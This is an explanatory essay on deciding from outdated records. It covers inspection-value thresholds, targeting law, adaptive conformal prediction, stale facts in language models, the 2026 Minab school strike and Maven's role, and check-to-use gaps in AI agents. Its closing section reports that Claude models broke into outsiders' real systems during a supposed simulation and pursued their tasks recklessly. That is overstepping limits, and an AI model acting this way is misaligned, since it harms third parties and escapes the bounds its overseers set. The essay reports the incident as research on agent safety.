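The council can also send an inspector. A perfect inspection would let the council choose correctly every time, saving the average cost of the better uninformed choice. The inspection is worth buying if its price is below the smaller of (1 − p) · C_w and p · C_m. Suppose one unit of cost is €10,000.

| p | Expected cost of demolishing | Expected cost of waiting | Most that a perfect check is worth |
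|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | €297,000 | €7,000 | €7,000 |
| 99% | €9,900 | €9,900 | €9,900 |
| 99.9% | €990 | €9,990 | €990 |

The check is most valuable at the threshold, where the council is least sure whether to demolish the building. At 70%, the council wouldn't demolish it without a check, so the risk of losing €297,000 doesn't make the check more valuable.

A €200 visit is worth paying for whenever p is between 2% and 99.98%. For the Dock Road record, p drops below the upper limit about a day and a half after an inspection. The 73 days therefore apply only if no inspector is available. If one is available, the council should inspect again just before it demolishes anything. Medicine has used the same reasoning for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. A doctor should withhold treatment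 below the lower threshold, treat without a test above the upper one, and test only in between.

The calculation counts the value of an up-to-date entry for only one decision. If the tax office and the fire brigade both use the register, that value is higher than the figure in the table.

Suppose that an inspector who rings the doorbell is right 95% of the time, whether or not anybody lives there. A report of "vacant" multiplies the odds of vacancy by 0.95/0.05 = 19, which raises p from 70% to 97.8%. This is still below 99%, so the council would leave the building standing whatever the inspector reported, and a single visit is worth nothing for this decision. A second, independent report of "vacant" would raise p to 99.9%. The two visits are worth about €5,600, compared with €7,000 for a perfect check.

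The second visit may not be independent of the first, though. If the tenants are on holiday, an inspector who returns the next day will find nobody in again. If a second visit repeats a false "vacant" half the time, two "vacant" reports leave p at 98.8%, just short of the threshold, so it would be better to come back in a different month or read the water meter. In the extreme case, two databases copied the same survey, and their agreement adds no evidence.

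Errors can also be correlated across buildings. Suppose 100 buildings are recorded as vacant, and each record has a 99% chance of being right. On average one record is wrong, but if only a decision to house refugees in all 100 buildings could make the records wrong, then they are either all right or all wrong. The threshold stays the same if the costs add up, but a single visit would now settle all 100 cases, so it could be worth a hundred times as much as a visit that settles one.

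### Whether the legal presumption is a threshold of this kind

The threshold formula seems to answer a question that Article 52(3) leaves open, namely how much doubt about a school's use triggers the presumption that it is civilian. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, propose something close to it. In their view, an attack on an uncertain target is lawful if

V_DE · P_DE > V_UH · P_UH

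The left side is the value of the desired military effect (V_DE) times the probability of achieving it (P_DE). The right side is the weight of the unintended harm to civilians or civilian objects (V_UH) times the probability of causing it (P_UH). P_DE includes the probability p that the attacker has identified the target correctly, and P_UH includes 1 − p. If the remaining factors are equal on both sides, the condition reduces to p > V_UH / (V_UH + V_DE), which is the rule for the demolition.

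There is a reasonable case for this reading. The rule of proportionality already requires weighing military advantage against civilian harm. The ICRC's guidance on civilians who take part in fighting also lists the urgency of the situation and the harm from a mistaken decision among the factors that determine how much doubt is acceptable. The formula can also account for the age of information. Schmitt and Schauss compare live video of an insurgent commander entering a building with an informant's report, several days old, that he will be there, and expect the video to give greater certainty. Such differences matter in practice. Just Security recounts an investigation by the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal of more than 100 coalition airstrikes in northern Iraq in 2016 and 2017. One in five had killed civilians, and many of the deaths appeared to result from flawed or outdated intelligence.

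Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying the formula mechanically, since nobody can put exact numbers on these values. The more serious objection is that legal duties are not trade-offs between gains and harms. If a commander values a target at 19 times the harm of a mistake, the threshold falls to 5%, and the formula would allow an attack on a building that is 95% likely to be an ordinary school. In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) argues that balancing would let soldiers intentionally kill people who are almost certainly civilians. He would forbid an attack on anyone whom the soldier does not reasonably believe to be a combatant, whatever the military gain. He would let the required certainty vary with the harm of errors only above that minimum, and even there he gives extra weight to the difference between killing and letting die.

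With f as the minimum, the rule becomes

p > max(f, C_w / (C_w + C_m))

Scholars disagree about where to set the minimum, f. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) replies to Haque that f should be the preponderance of the evidence, roughly anything above 50%. It also argues that weighing killing against letting die again once the minimum is met counts the same consideration twice. Schmitt and Schauss accept that speculation is never enough, but give no number.

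Haque's argument concerns people, so it applies most directly to a school with people inside. It also makes old records harder to rely on. According to Schmitt and Schauss's summary of his view, the evidence must clearly favour the conclusion and be substantial enough to support any belief at all. Suppose that soldiers occupy 90% of the schools in a region. A year-old report about one school might leave p near 90%, but almost all of that figure would come from the other schools. An attacker could pass a threshold of 85% with hardly any evidence about that school.

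Article 52(3) does not mention the value of the target, so reading the presumption as a minimum level of certainty seems more faithful to the text than reading it as a trade-off. The duty to verify also differs from the cost model, which lets the council skip an inspection that costs more than it saves on average. Article 57 requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target. Governments can also set a threshold as policy, as the White House did in 2013 when it required "near certainty" about the target for counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities.

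The word "presume" is controversial. Writing for the Lieber Institute, the law professor Arthur van Coller suggests that the US Manual should instead tell soldiers to treat a doubtful target as civilian until they can make a good-faith decision.

### Declining to answer

A classifier can abstain, which means it returns no label and refers the case to someone else. If a referral costs k, the classifier should abstain when both demolishing and waiting have an expected cost above k. This is the same calculation as for the inspector's visit. Abstention helps only if somebody takes the case. In the meantime, the building should stay standing, because the council can't undo a demolition.

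Language models do not reliably abstain when they should. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer. The models' stated confidence stayed about the same, which is correct because the penalty doesn't change the chance of being right. But the models failed to abstain when the penalty was high enough that answering would lower their expected score, and they would have scored higher by acting on their stated confidence. A developer may therefore get better results by having ordinary code compare the stated confidence with the threshold for answering.

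All of this assumes that p is accurate. If nobody knows how fast records age, a program can learn from its mistakes how cautious to be. The best-known method builds on conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels instead of one. The program scores how badly each possible label fits a case. To miss the correct label at most 10% of the time, it keeps every label whose score is at or below about the 90th percentile of the correct labels' scores in past cases. For a building, the set might be "vacant", "occupied" or both, and returning both amounts to abstaining. The guarantee holds if the past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, but drift breaks that assumption.

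Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error rate with one that moves:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target error rate and α_t is the rate that the program uses for case t. The value of err_t is 1 if the set missed the correct label and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which makes later sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes therefore cancel one miss. If α_t falls below zero, the set includes every label and can't miss, so α_t rises again. This keeps α_t within narrow limits, and the average error over T cases can differ from α by at most

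(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (Tγ)

The bound holds for any sequence of data. Starting from α_1 = 0.1, the bound is 181/T, where T is the number of cases. The average error could therefore be as high as 28% after 1,000 cases and 11.8% after 10,000. In practice the method can do much better than the bound. On share prices, including those of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis, it stayed close to 90% coverage over two-year windows, while a version with a fixed rate fell well below that level.

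The guarantee covers the long-run average, not any single case. A program could meet a 10% error target by listing both labels for nine of every ten buildings and no label for the tenth, without using any information about the buildings. If hospitals make up 3% of the cases, a program could miss every hospital and still meet that target. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adds bounds for shorter periods, but these also apply to error rates rather than single cases.

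The method also needs feedback, because someone has to find out the correct label before the program can compute err_t. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) speeds up the adaptation by revising past calculations, but its guarantee depends on the same sequence of hits and misses. The adjustment is slower when labels arrive late, and if nobody ever visits the buildings that the council leaves standing, the program can't learn from those cases.

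### Whether a language model's confidence falls as its facts age

A language model usually stores no date with a fact, so it can't apply an ageing formula directly. Its confidence could serve the same purpose if that confidence fell as facts went out of date. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested for this drop in six small open models whose training data ended between September 2022 and June 2024. The study asked 3,511 questions about who held a post or owned a company, and measured the entropy of the answers, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more alternatives.

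Average entropy, which rises as confidence falls, was 1.12 for correct answers about facts that had not changed, 1.99 for outdated answers and 2.93 for invented ones, but the groups overlapped heavily. A screen that flagged answers above the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of the outdated ones, and 31% of the outdated answers were given with more confidence than the median correct answer. On questions about years after the training data ended, existing measures of uncertainty averaged between 0.49 and 0.54 at telling changed facts from unchanged ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

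A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity did much better, at 0.83 to 0.95. A model can't contain news from after its training, so this classifier presumably detects signs that a fact is likely to change, much as λ does for vacant buildings. Elbadry and colleagues also asked pairs of models identical questions where the post had changed hands between the models' cutoffs. The classifier almost always gave the older model the higher score, so it wasn't responding only to the question's wording. The classifier needs labelled examples of changed facts and access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models don't have.

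*TiEBe* (2025) found that most models refused to answer more often when asked about notable events from 2023 to 2025, close to or past the end of their training data, than about events from earlier periods. This is weak evidence that a model would also refuse when its stored answer is out of date. A model whose training data didn't cover an event has no answer to recall, but a model asked to name a prime minister can recall a name that was once correct and may no longer be.

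Other recent work leaves the question partly open. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) tested whether confidence estimates stay calibrated as further training changes what a model knows. Training the estimators on several stages of a model helped, but left substantial room for improvement. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) tested factual accuracy only on claims whose truth does not change over time.

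### Which record to check first

An agent that can look things up doesn't need to be certain if it knows when to look. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025), people judged whether an agent should call a tool again or answer from the earlier conversation, given the time that had passed. The agents' choices matched these judgments poorly, even when every message had a timestamp.

Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six stored memories and let them check the sources of only two. According to one memory, a discount had driven customers away and the company must not repeat it. A newer record had withdrawn this ban. In the main run, with six models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the agents checked the ban's source in about a fifth of cases. When the ban was out of date, 77% of their decisions still followed it. When the experimenter used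 one of the two checks on the ban, 145 of 150 decisions followed the current record, compared with 34 of 150 when the agents chose which sources to check.

Showing the date of the latest source record beside each memory did not materially change what the agents checked. But a one-sentence instruction to prefer checking memories that state a limit on an action under consideration raised the share of correct decisions by 89 percentage points in a set of memories with three such limits. This fits the calculation for the inspector's visit, since a check has value only if its result could change the decision. The instruction would not help when the outdated memory is a permission, like the approval to demolish the building on Dock Road.

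## The strike on the school in Minab in February 2026

An outdated label that permits an action can do far more damage than one that forbids it. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Eleven days later, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps to develop targets, had given US Central Command, which was running the war, data that coded the building as a military target. The building had once belonged to a naval base, but it had been a school for years.

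The Pentagon has not published its findings. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), published in Newsweek, noted that it was still unreleased on 26 November. Most of what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials, and several important details come from a single news organisation.

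### From naval base to school

Satellite images from 2013 show the building inside a compound of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. The Times found that by 2016 a fence separated it from the base. The watchtowers near it disappeared, and it gained three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. It is unclear exactly when lessons began. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes dozens of online photos of the school's children and an entry for the school in a local business listing.

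Two other dates come from second-hand accounts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan summary of a Bloomberg investigation, mentions a 2018 image that already showed a football pitch and playground markings. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relies mainly on a Los Angeles Times report, says an American analyst made a note of the changes in 2019.

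| Date | The building | American records |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Part of a naval base | Military site |
| 2016 | Behind a fence, with its own entrance | Military site |
| 2018 | Bright walls, football pitch, playground markings | Military site |
| 2019 | School | Military site in the target database, and a note of the changes in a separate tool |
| 28 February 2026 | School with pupils inside | Military site in the target database |

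The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* infers from the images that the compound entered the database well over ten years ago. If so, the entry was probably correct at first and became outdated when the building changed.

Legal examples usually have soldiers moving into a school, but at Minab a military building had become a school. This made the outdated entry more dangerous, because an army that still lists a school as a barracks may bomb it, whereas the opposite mistake may lead the army to miss a chance to attack. The presumption of civilian status also gives less protection in such a case, because it applies when there is doubt, and an officer who reads "military" in the official database may have none. Under the US Manual, information that a building is military can displace the presumption, and the DIA's code was such information.

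The school still shared a block with the base. At a House hearing on 19 May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, referred to "the girl's school that is an active IRGC [Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps] base", as quoted by Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties. Cooper may have meant the base next door, which was a lawful target. But a separate building has its own status, even under the majority view that one room used by the military can turn a whole building into a military objective.

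### What happened on 28 February

Accounts differ on when the school was hit and by how many missiles. According to *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), the provincial governor said that missiles hit the school at 10.45, an hour after the air campaign began. Several of the witnesses and news outlets that Airwars quotes put the strike at about 11.20. By then the staff had begun calling parents to collect their children, and some parents died at the school. Airwars counts at least two missiles, while Iran's education ministry counted three. A July reconstruction by Associated Press (2026) refers to "at least one".

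The reported number of deaths has also changed. In March, Iranian officials reported at least 175. In April, the county prosecutor lowered an earlier total of 168 to 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a fetus. Airwars has since identified at least 157 people by name, including 123 children. Some reports still use the older figures. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) cited Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 adults.

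### Chances to correct the entry

The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official target database, MIDB, and commanders never received the note. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The Decoder reports that some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

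The analyst had identified the building and noticed the change. But nobody closed the old entry or revised what depended on it, so the building remained a target after the reason for targeting it no longer held. The military needed a way for a note in one system to change, or at least flag, an entry in another. A better image classifier would not have fixed this, because a person had already noticed what the images showed.

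Officials also reviewed the building several times without updating the database. The available reports don't explain what these reviews involved, but a reviewer who only checks that a target file matches the database will approve an outdated entry every time. The AI judges in the experiment with internet standards made a similar mistake when their record of replacements had gaps. Albergotti (2026) writes in Semafor, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that reviewers with outdated information had little reason for doubt unless they compared old satellite photos with current ones. Several approvals that rest on the same entry therefore add almost no evidence that the entry is still correct.

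According to The Decoder, the Times reported that the military had also used seven-year-old imagery. The classification failed because it did not reflect the current state of the building. When DIA data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update it with material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies and examines satellite images. Iran's navy had not been a priority for the DIA, which paid more attention to Iran's missiles and to China and North Korea.

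The images' age explains only part of this error. Images from seven years before the strike would date from about 2019, and the commercial image from 2018 already showed a playground. Unless the military's pictures were much worse, somebody could have recognised the school in them. The reviewers seem more likely to have misread the images, or to have used them to locate the building without asking what it was for.

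The last reported failure is harder to blame on the database. In an article carried by KEYT, CNN reported that important databases contained warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly outdated, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of its sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. So the military had a test for when an old judgment needed checking, and the test gave the right result, but no rule kept a target that failed the test off the list until somebody had checked it.

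Nobody has reported how many entries carried such a warning. If most of them did, the warning would not have distinguished the school from the other entries. The New Arab reports that analysts could not update everything before the strikes. But commanders could have struck fewer targets on the first day. A building doesn't move, so postponing an attack on it is usually less risky than postponing one on a missile launcher.

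Two more checks might have caught the mistake. One was target vetting, an optional step in American doctrine that tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it. The other was a review by specialists in preventing civilian harm. According to Erfan's summary, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had cut such staff by about 90%, that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that none of these specialists reviewed the Minab site.

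The Times compared the strike with the worst mistake of the Kosovo war, the 1999 American airstrike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three Chinese citizens. Working from outdated maps, the CIA had mistaken the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, the agency's director, later told Congress that "database maintenance is one of the basic elements of our intelligence effort" and that it had suffered because his staff were overstretched.

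In the first error, the CIA confused one entity with another, whereas the DIA had the right building but an outdated status for it. The second error looks much the same in both cases, because one organisation treated a label from another as verified. A description of the building at the time of the attack would have exposed both mistakes.

### What the Maven system did

The most disputed question is whether artificial intelligence contributed. The US military planned strikes on Iran with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that a user can pick a target the software has detected, compare the available weapons by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch its effects. Albergotti adds that Maven can suggest and rank targets, and that it uses language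 models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents.

In March, Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blamed humans. They said the base was a deliberate target, meaning one that planners select in advance, and that it probably came from a list the United States had compiled over decades. The military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti also argues that AI probably wouldn't have made this mistake, because it can search far more material than human analysts can, and even an ordinary internet search would have found the school. The officials who spoke to the Times that month also thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

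In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it didn't. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

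Some headlines went further than the reported finding. Erfan's headline says the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike, and the headline of a French article on the same investigation, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, attributes it to Palantir's AI. The body of each article describes AI as one of several contributing factors.

The two sets of sources may be answering different questions. Semafor's explain how the wrong label got into the list, and Bloomberg's explain why nobody removed it before the strike. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but can amplify existing failures. One way it can do this is by increasing the number of targets. If 99% of the labels on a list are right, a list of 100 targets contains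 about one mistake and a list of 1,000 contains about ten, even if the software makes no errors of its own.

Some evidence also suggests that haste was not the main cause. The analyst's note was almost seven years old, and officials had reviewed the building several times, apparently without anyone correcting the entry. A slower campaign using the same database might well have hit the same school. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the other killed ten civilians in 2021 after the military misidentified them. But people with more time might have acted on the warnings that commanders bypassed.

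The public still does not know whether Maven suggested the school as a target or only displayed an entry that people had already selected. It also does not know whether the screen showed how old the intelligence was, or whether it showed the warnings in other databases. Albergotti's experts could not tell whether anyone had asked for computer vision software to compare old and new pictures of the site.

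Accounts of Claude's role also differ. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to the Times, Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both accounts could describe the same work, depending on what counts as a suggestion, and neither shows that Claude processed anything about the school.

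The expectation that Maven would catch stale data matters regardless of what the software did, because if the staff relied on Maven to check the intelligence and Palantir considered that the military's job, nobody was checking it. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies. Some targeting experts also want automatic comparisons with public services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any mismatch. This would probably have worked in Minab, since the school had a website and a business listing. It would help less with a recently opened clinic, and an enemy who knew about the check could add a false school to the map.

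Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can speed up that kind of error.

### The duty to verify

*When Intelligence Fails*, a late-March analysis in Just Security, identifies two possible violations of the law of armed conflict in the strike. The first is attacking a civilian object. The school was not a military objective on 28 February, regardless of what anyone believed, but the United States considers an attack lawful if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was a military objective. The second is failing to do everything feasible to verify the target, which can be a violation on its own.

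The analysis argues that this duty requires at least reasonably current target data. The target was a fixed building, and unclassified satellite images showed its new use. American doctrine also requires officers to consult all sources of intelligence rather than simply accept a code from a database. A military lawyer who reviewed the target would not have found the error if the file contained only the DIA's classification.

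The best defence is probably that nobody could have verified more than 1,000 targets in the time available. But the United States, unlike a unit under fire, could choose when to begin the campaign and how many targets to strike on the first day, so it could probably have left some of them for later.

The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, sets a higher standard for a war crime, requiring that the attacker intentionally direct an attack against a civilian object. The United States is not a party to the treaty, and a mistake caused by an old database entry would fall well short of that standard anyway. Commanders can also be responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they consciously disregard clear information about those crimes. Just Security considered such responsibility unlikely unless somebody had specifically warned the commanders that the building was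 misclassified.

CNN later reported that warnings about old information had been bypassed, which makes it harder to argue that relying on the old label was reasonable. This doesn't establish intent, because a warning that information is old doesn't identify a particular target as a school. It could also matter for dereliction of duty, an offence under American military law that can rest on negligence. Just Security considers this the more realistic charge, provided that investigators can tie the failure to a particular person.

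Just Security describes parents receiving calls after the first explosion, before further missiles hit, and asks whether anyone reassessed the attack in between. A Red Crescent doctor gave a similar account. But a teacher whom Airwars quotes put the gap between the first two missiles at less than a minute, and an 11-year-old survivor remembered a few seconds. If they are right, nobody had time to reassess the attack, and the relevant decision was the earlier one to send more than one missile at the building.

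Lawyers were still examining the evidence in November, when *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examined whether the strike broke the law. Without the Pentagon's report, nobody outside the government can establish what each officer knew.

### After the strike

A system that learns from its mistakes could have received the correct label for the school quickly. Within a week, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment indicated that the United States had hit the school, according to CNN. In the third stage, Defense Intelligence Agency analysts normally review all the relevant images and other intelligence, but nobody had ordered that review by early July.

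Central Command also let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews. CNN's sources said this information could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid further mistakes. A US official disagreed about the missing review, saying the independent investigation was meant to replace it and both could not happen at once, but another source said they could have.

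According to CNN's reporting in the Egypt Independent, lawmakers have said that the investigating general, who came from outside Central Command, submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command has held it since. The US official said the report was delayed because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, which required further examination.

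That explanation is also a reason to share the findings within the military quickly. If the failures go back years, any other entry that nobody had updated since the mid-2010s could contain the same kind of error, and the campaign had struck 13,000 targets by the end of the first month. It is not publicly known whether Central Command rechecked its other old entries after Minab.

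## AI agents that act on a status that may have changed

The building at Minab changed years before the strike, but an AI agent can act on an outdated status only a minute after the change. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as reading a list or sending an email, and receives the result before choosing the next one. Suppose a manager asks an agent to email a project's budget to everyone with access to the project.

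| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10.00.00 | The agent reads the access list, which includes a colleague called Priya |
| 10.00.30 | An administrator withdraws Priya's access because she has changed teams |
| 10.01.30 | The agent emails the budget to everyone on the list it read |

The agent judged Priya's status correctly at 10.00.00, and it would get full marks on a benchmark that scored only that judgment. But whether she may have the budget depends on her status when the agent sends it 90 seconds later. The check-to-use gap is the time between checking a status and acting on it, during which the status can change.

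Such accidents are rare for any one email. If a person loses access to a project once every two years on average, at random moments, the chance of losing it in a given 90 seconds is about 1 in 700,000. A company whose agents send 10,000 such emails a day, each to one person, would still make about five such mistakes a year. The true number could be higher, because the moments may not be random. For example, a reorganisation might prompt both the request for a new budget and the changes to the list.

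An agent's own actions can also change a status it has already checked. Suppose the manager wants the agent to add a contractor to the project's shared folder and then save the budget there. If the agent checked who could open the folder before adding him, that check is now out of date.

Some actions can't be undone. Once Priya has downloaded the attachment, correcting the list doesn't get it back. If the agent had sent a link instead, the file server would have checked her access when she clicked it, and would have blocked the download.

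### How common the gap is

Programmers call this problem "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU, and have long known it from operating systems, where a file can change after a program checks it but before the program uses it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) introduced TOCTOU-Bench, the first benchmark of the problem for language-model agents. Lilienthal and Hong started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, an existing test with simulated banking, travel, office and chat software. They kept 66 after removing tasks about malicious instructions and tasks that need only one tool call, since checking and then acting takes at least two.

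They then went through the correct sequence of calls for each task by hand. They counted a task as vulnerable if an early call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call depends on it being unchanged. Of the 66 tasks, 56 were vulnerable. A task counts even if nothing changes during the test, so the figure measures how often an agent is exposed, not how often it does harm.

Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences, mainly with the model GPT-4o:

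- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. The requests were so explicit that they left little room for a different plan.
- A monitor halted the agent before risky pairs of calls, which GPT-4o had identified in advance from descriptions of the tools. It caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% of those in the agent's plans. The descriptions don't show what the user wants, which often determines whether a pair is risky.
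- Fusing two calls into one shortened the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the chat software, because the model no longer stops to think between them.

If changes happen at random moments, a gap 24 times shorter leads to about 24 times fewer accidents, so fusing the check and the action seems by far the most useful of these. However, the model then can't read the result of the check before the action follows, so somebody has to write the condition into the tool. That works for "send only if she still has access" but not for "send only if her last message sounds urgent".

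Lilienthal and Hong report that the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8% with all three defences in place. The 12% is hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66, which is 83%. The numbers would fit if only the vulnerabilities detected by the monitor were counted. The monitor catches 14% of vulnerable sequences, which is about 8 of 56, and 8 of 66 is 12%. In that case, most of the vulnerable runs went uncounted both before and after the defences were added.

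### Web pages that change while the agent is thinking

An agent that uses a browser faces the same problem within a single step. It looks at a page and spends perhaps ten seconds deciding what to click, and by then the page may have changed. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents on nine artificial pages and five real websites, with three kinds of change. Sometimes the layout moved, as when an advertisement loaded over the link the agent wanted. Sometimes the data changed, as when a ticket rose from $500 to $700 after the user had set a limit of $600. In the other cases, something expired, such as a one-time password.

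Seven of the ten agents failed all 14 cases. The other three coped with moving layouts because they select a button by its identity in the page's code, not by its position on the screen. If the button disappears, the click usually fails instead of landing on something else. But these three also failed whenever the data changed or something expired, because selecting the right button doesn't help if, for example, the price beside it has gone up.

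Jiang and colleagues propose logging every relevant change to the page while the model is thinking. Just before the agent acts, a program checks the log. If the log is empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the program cancels it and alerts the user. For one of the agents, with each case run ten times, this reduced the number of cases with a failure from 14 to none. Warning the agent about page updates in the prompt made no measurable difference, since it still planned its action on the old page and carried it out on the new one.

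The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds. A larger drawback is that the agent will sometimes stop unnecessarily, because many pages change constantly for harmless reasons. An agent that always stopped would have no failures by this measure, so the measure needs to be read alongside the share of tasks the agent completes. The log also contains only changes that reach the page, so it won't show that a shop has sold its last ticket until the page refreshes.

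### What it costs to close the gap

Rechecking shortens the gap but can't remove it, because the state can change just after the last check. A single operation that both checks and acts does remove it. The mail server could accept the instruction "send this to Priya if she has access" and carry it out in one step, during which the list can't change. Jiang and colleagues propose something similar for browsers, where an agent would submit a click with a condition and the browser would carry it out only if the condition still held. Whoever controls the state has to build such an operation. Browsers don't have a general version yet, and an army has no way to make a strike conditional on a school being empty.

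Another option is to lock the state, so that nobody can change the access list until the agent has finished. Other people then have to wait, and if the agent crashes, the list stays locked until a timer releases it. In Priya's case, if the agent took the lock before the administrator acted, the administrator couldn't withdraw her access until the budget had gone out. The email would be consistent with the list, but the result would not be what the administrator wanted.

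The agent's own permissions can go out of date too. Ding and colleagues point out that a stored credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to lapse. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers and finds the same flaw in permissions, file checks and installed plug-ins, where a system checks something once and then trusts it indefinitely. PORTICO, one of the systems reviewed, issues time-limited permissions and withdraws each one as soon as the agent finishes the subtask it was for.

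Choosing how long a permission lasts involves a trade-off. If permissions last ten minutes and nobody can cancel one early, an agent that loses its authorisation can carry on for up to ten minutes, and for five on average. With a one-minute limit, the average falls to 30 seconds, but the agent has to renew 60 times an hour instead of six. If a person has to approve each renewal, they will probably soon approve everything without looking. A permission can also run out halfway through a job and leave things worse than before the job started, for instance with half the files moved.

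Finally, developers can make an agent's actions reversible. Rashidi describes a system that groups an agent's actions into units it can undo, and every undo worked in its developers' own tests. But the system can restore only what it controls, such as files and settings. It can't undo external actions such as sending an email or making a payment, so the agent has to be right before it takes them, and it makes sense to reserve the slowest and most careful checks for those actions.

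### When the instruction about what is real is false

An agent may also have to judge the status of its whole environment. In a security exercise, its task is to break into computers that belong to the exercise, but an identical computer that belongs to a stranger is off limits. Because good exercises imitate real systems, the agent may not be able to tell the two apart by appearance.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into outsiders' systems. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. In July, Anthropic attributed the first three incidents to Claude treating the real systems as part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that view despite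 considerable evidence against it, and that they had pursued their tasks recklessly.

The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software in a public repository. Investigators showed fresh copies of the model each result it had received, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly said in about 1% of its steps that the systems were real. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the model's bias because the copies, unlike the model, hadn't read the statement that everything was simulated and were asked directly whether the results came from real systems.

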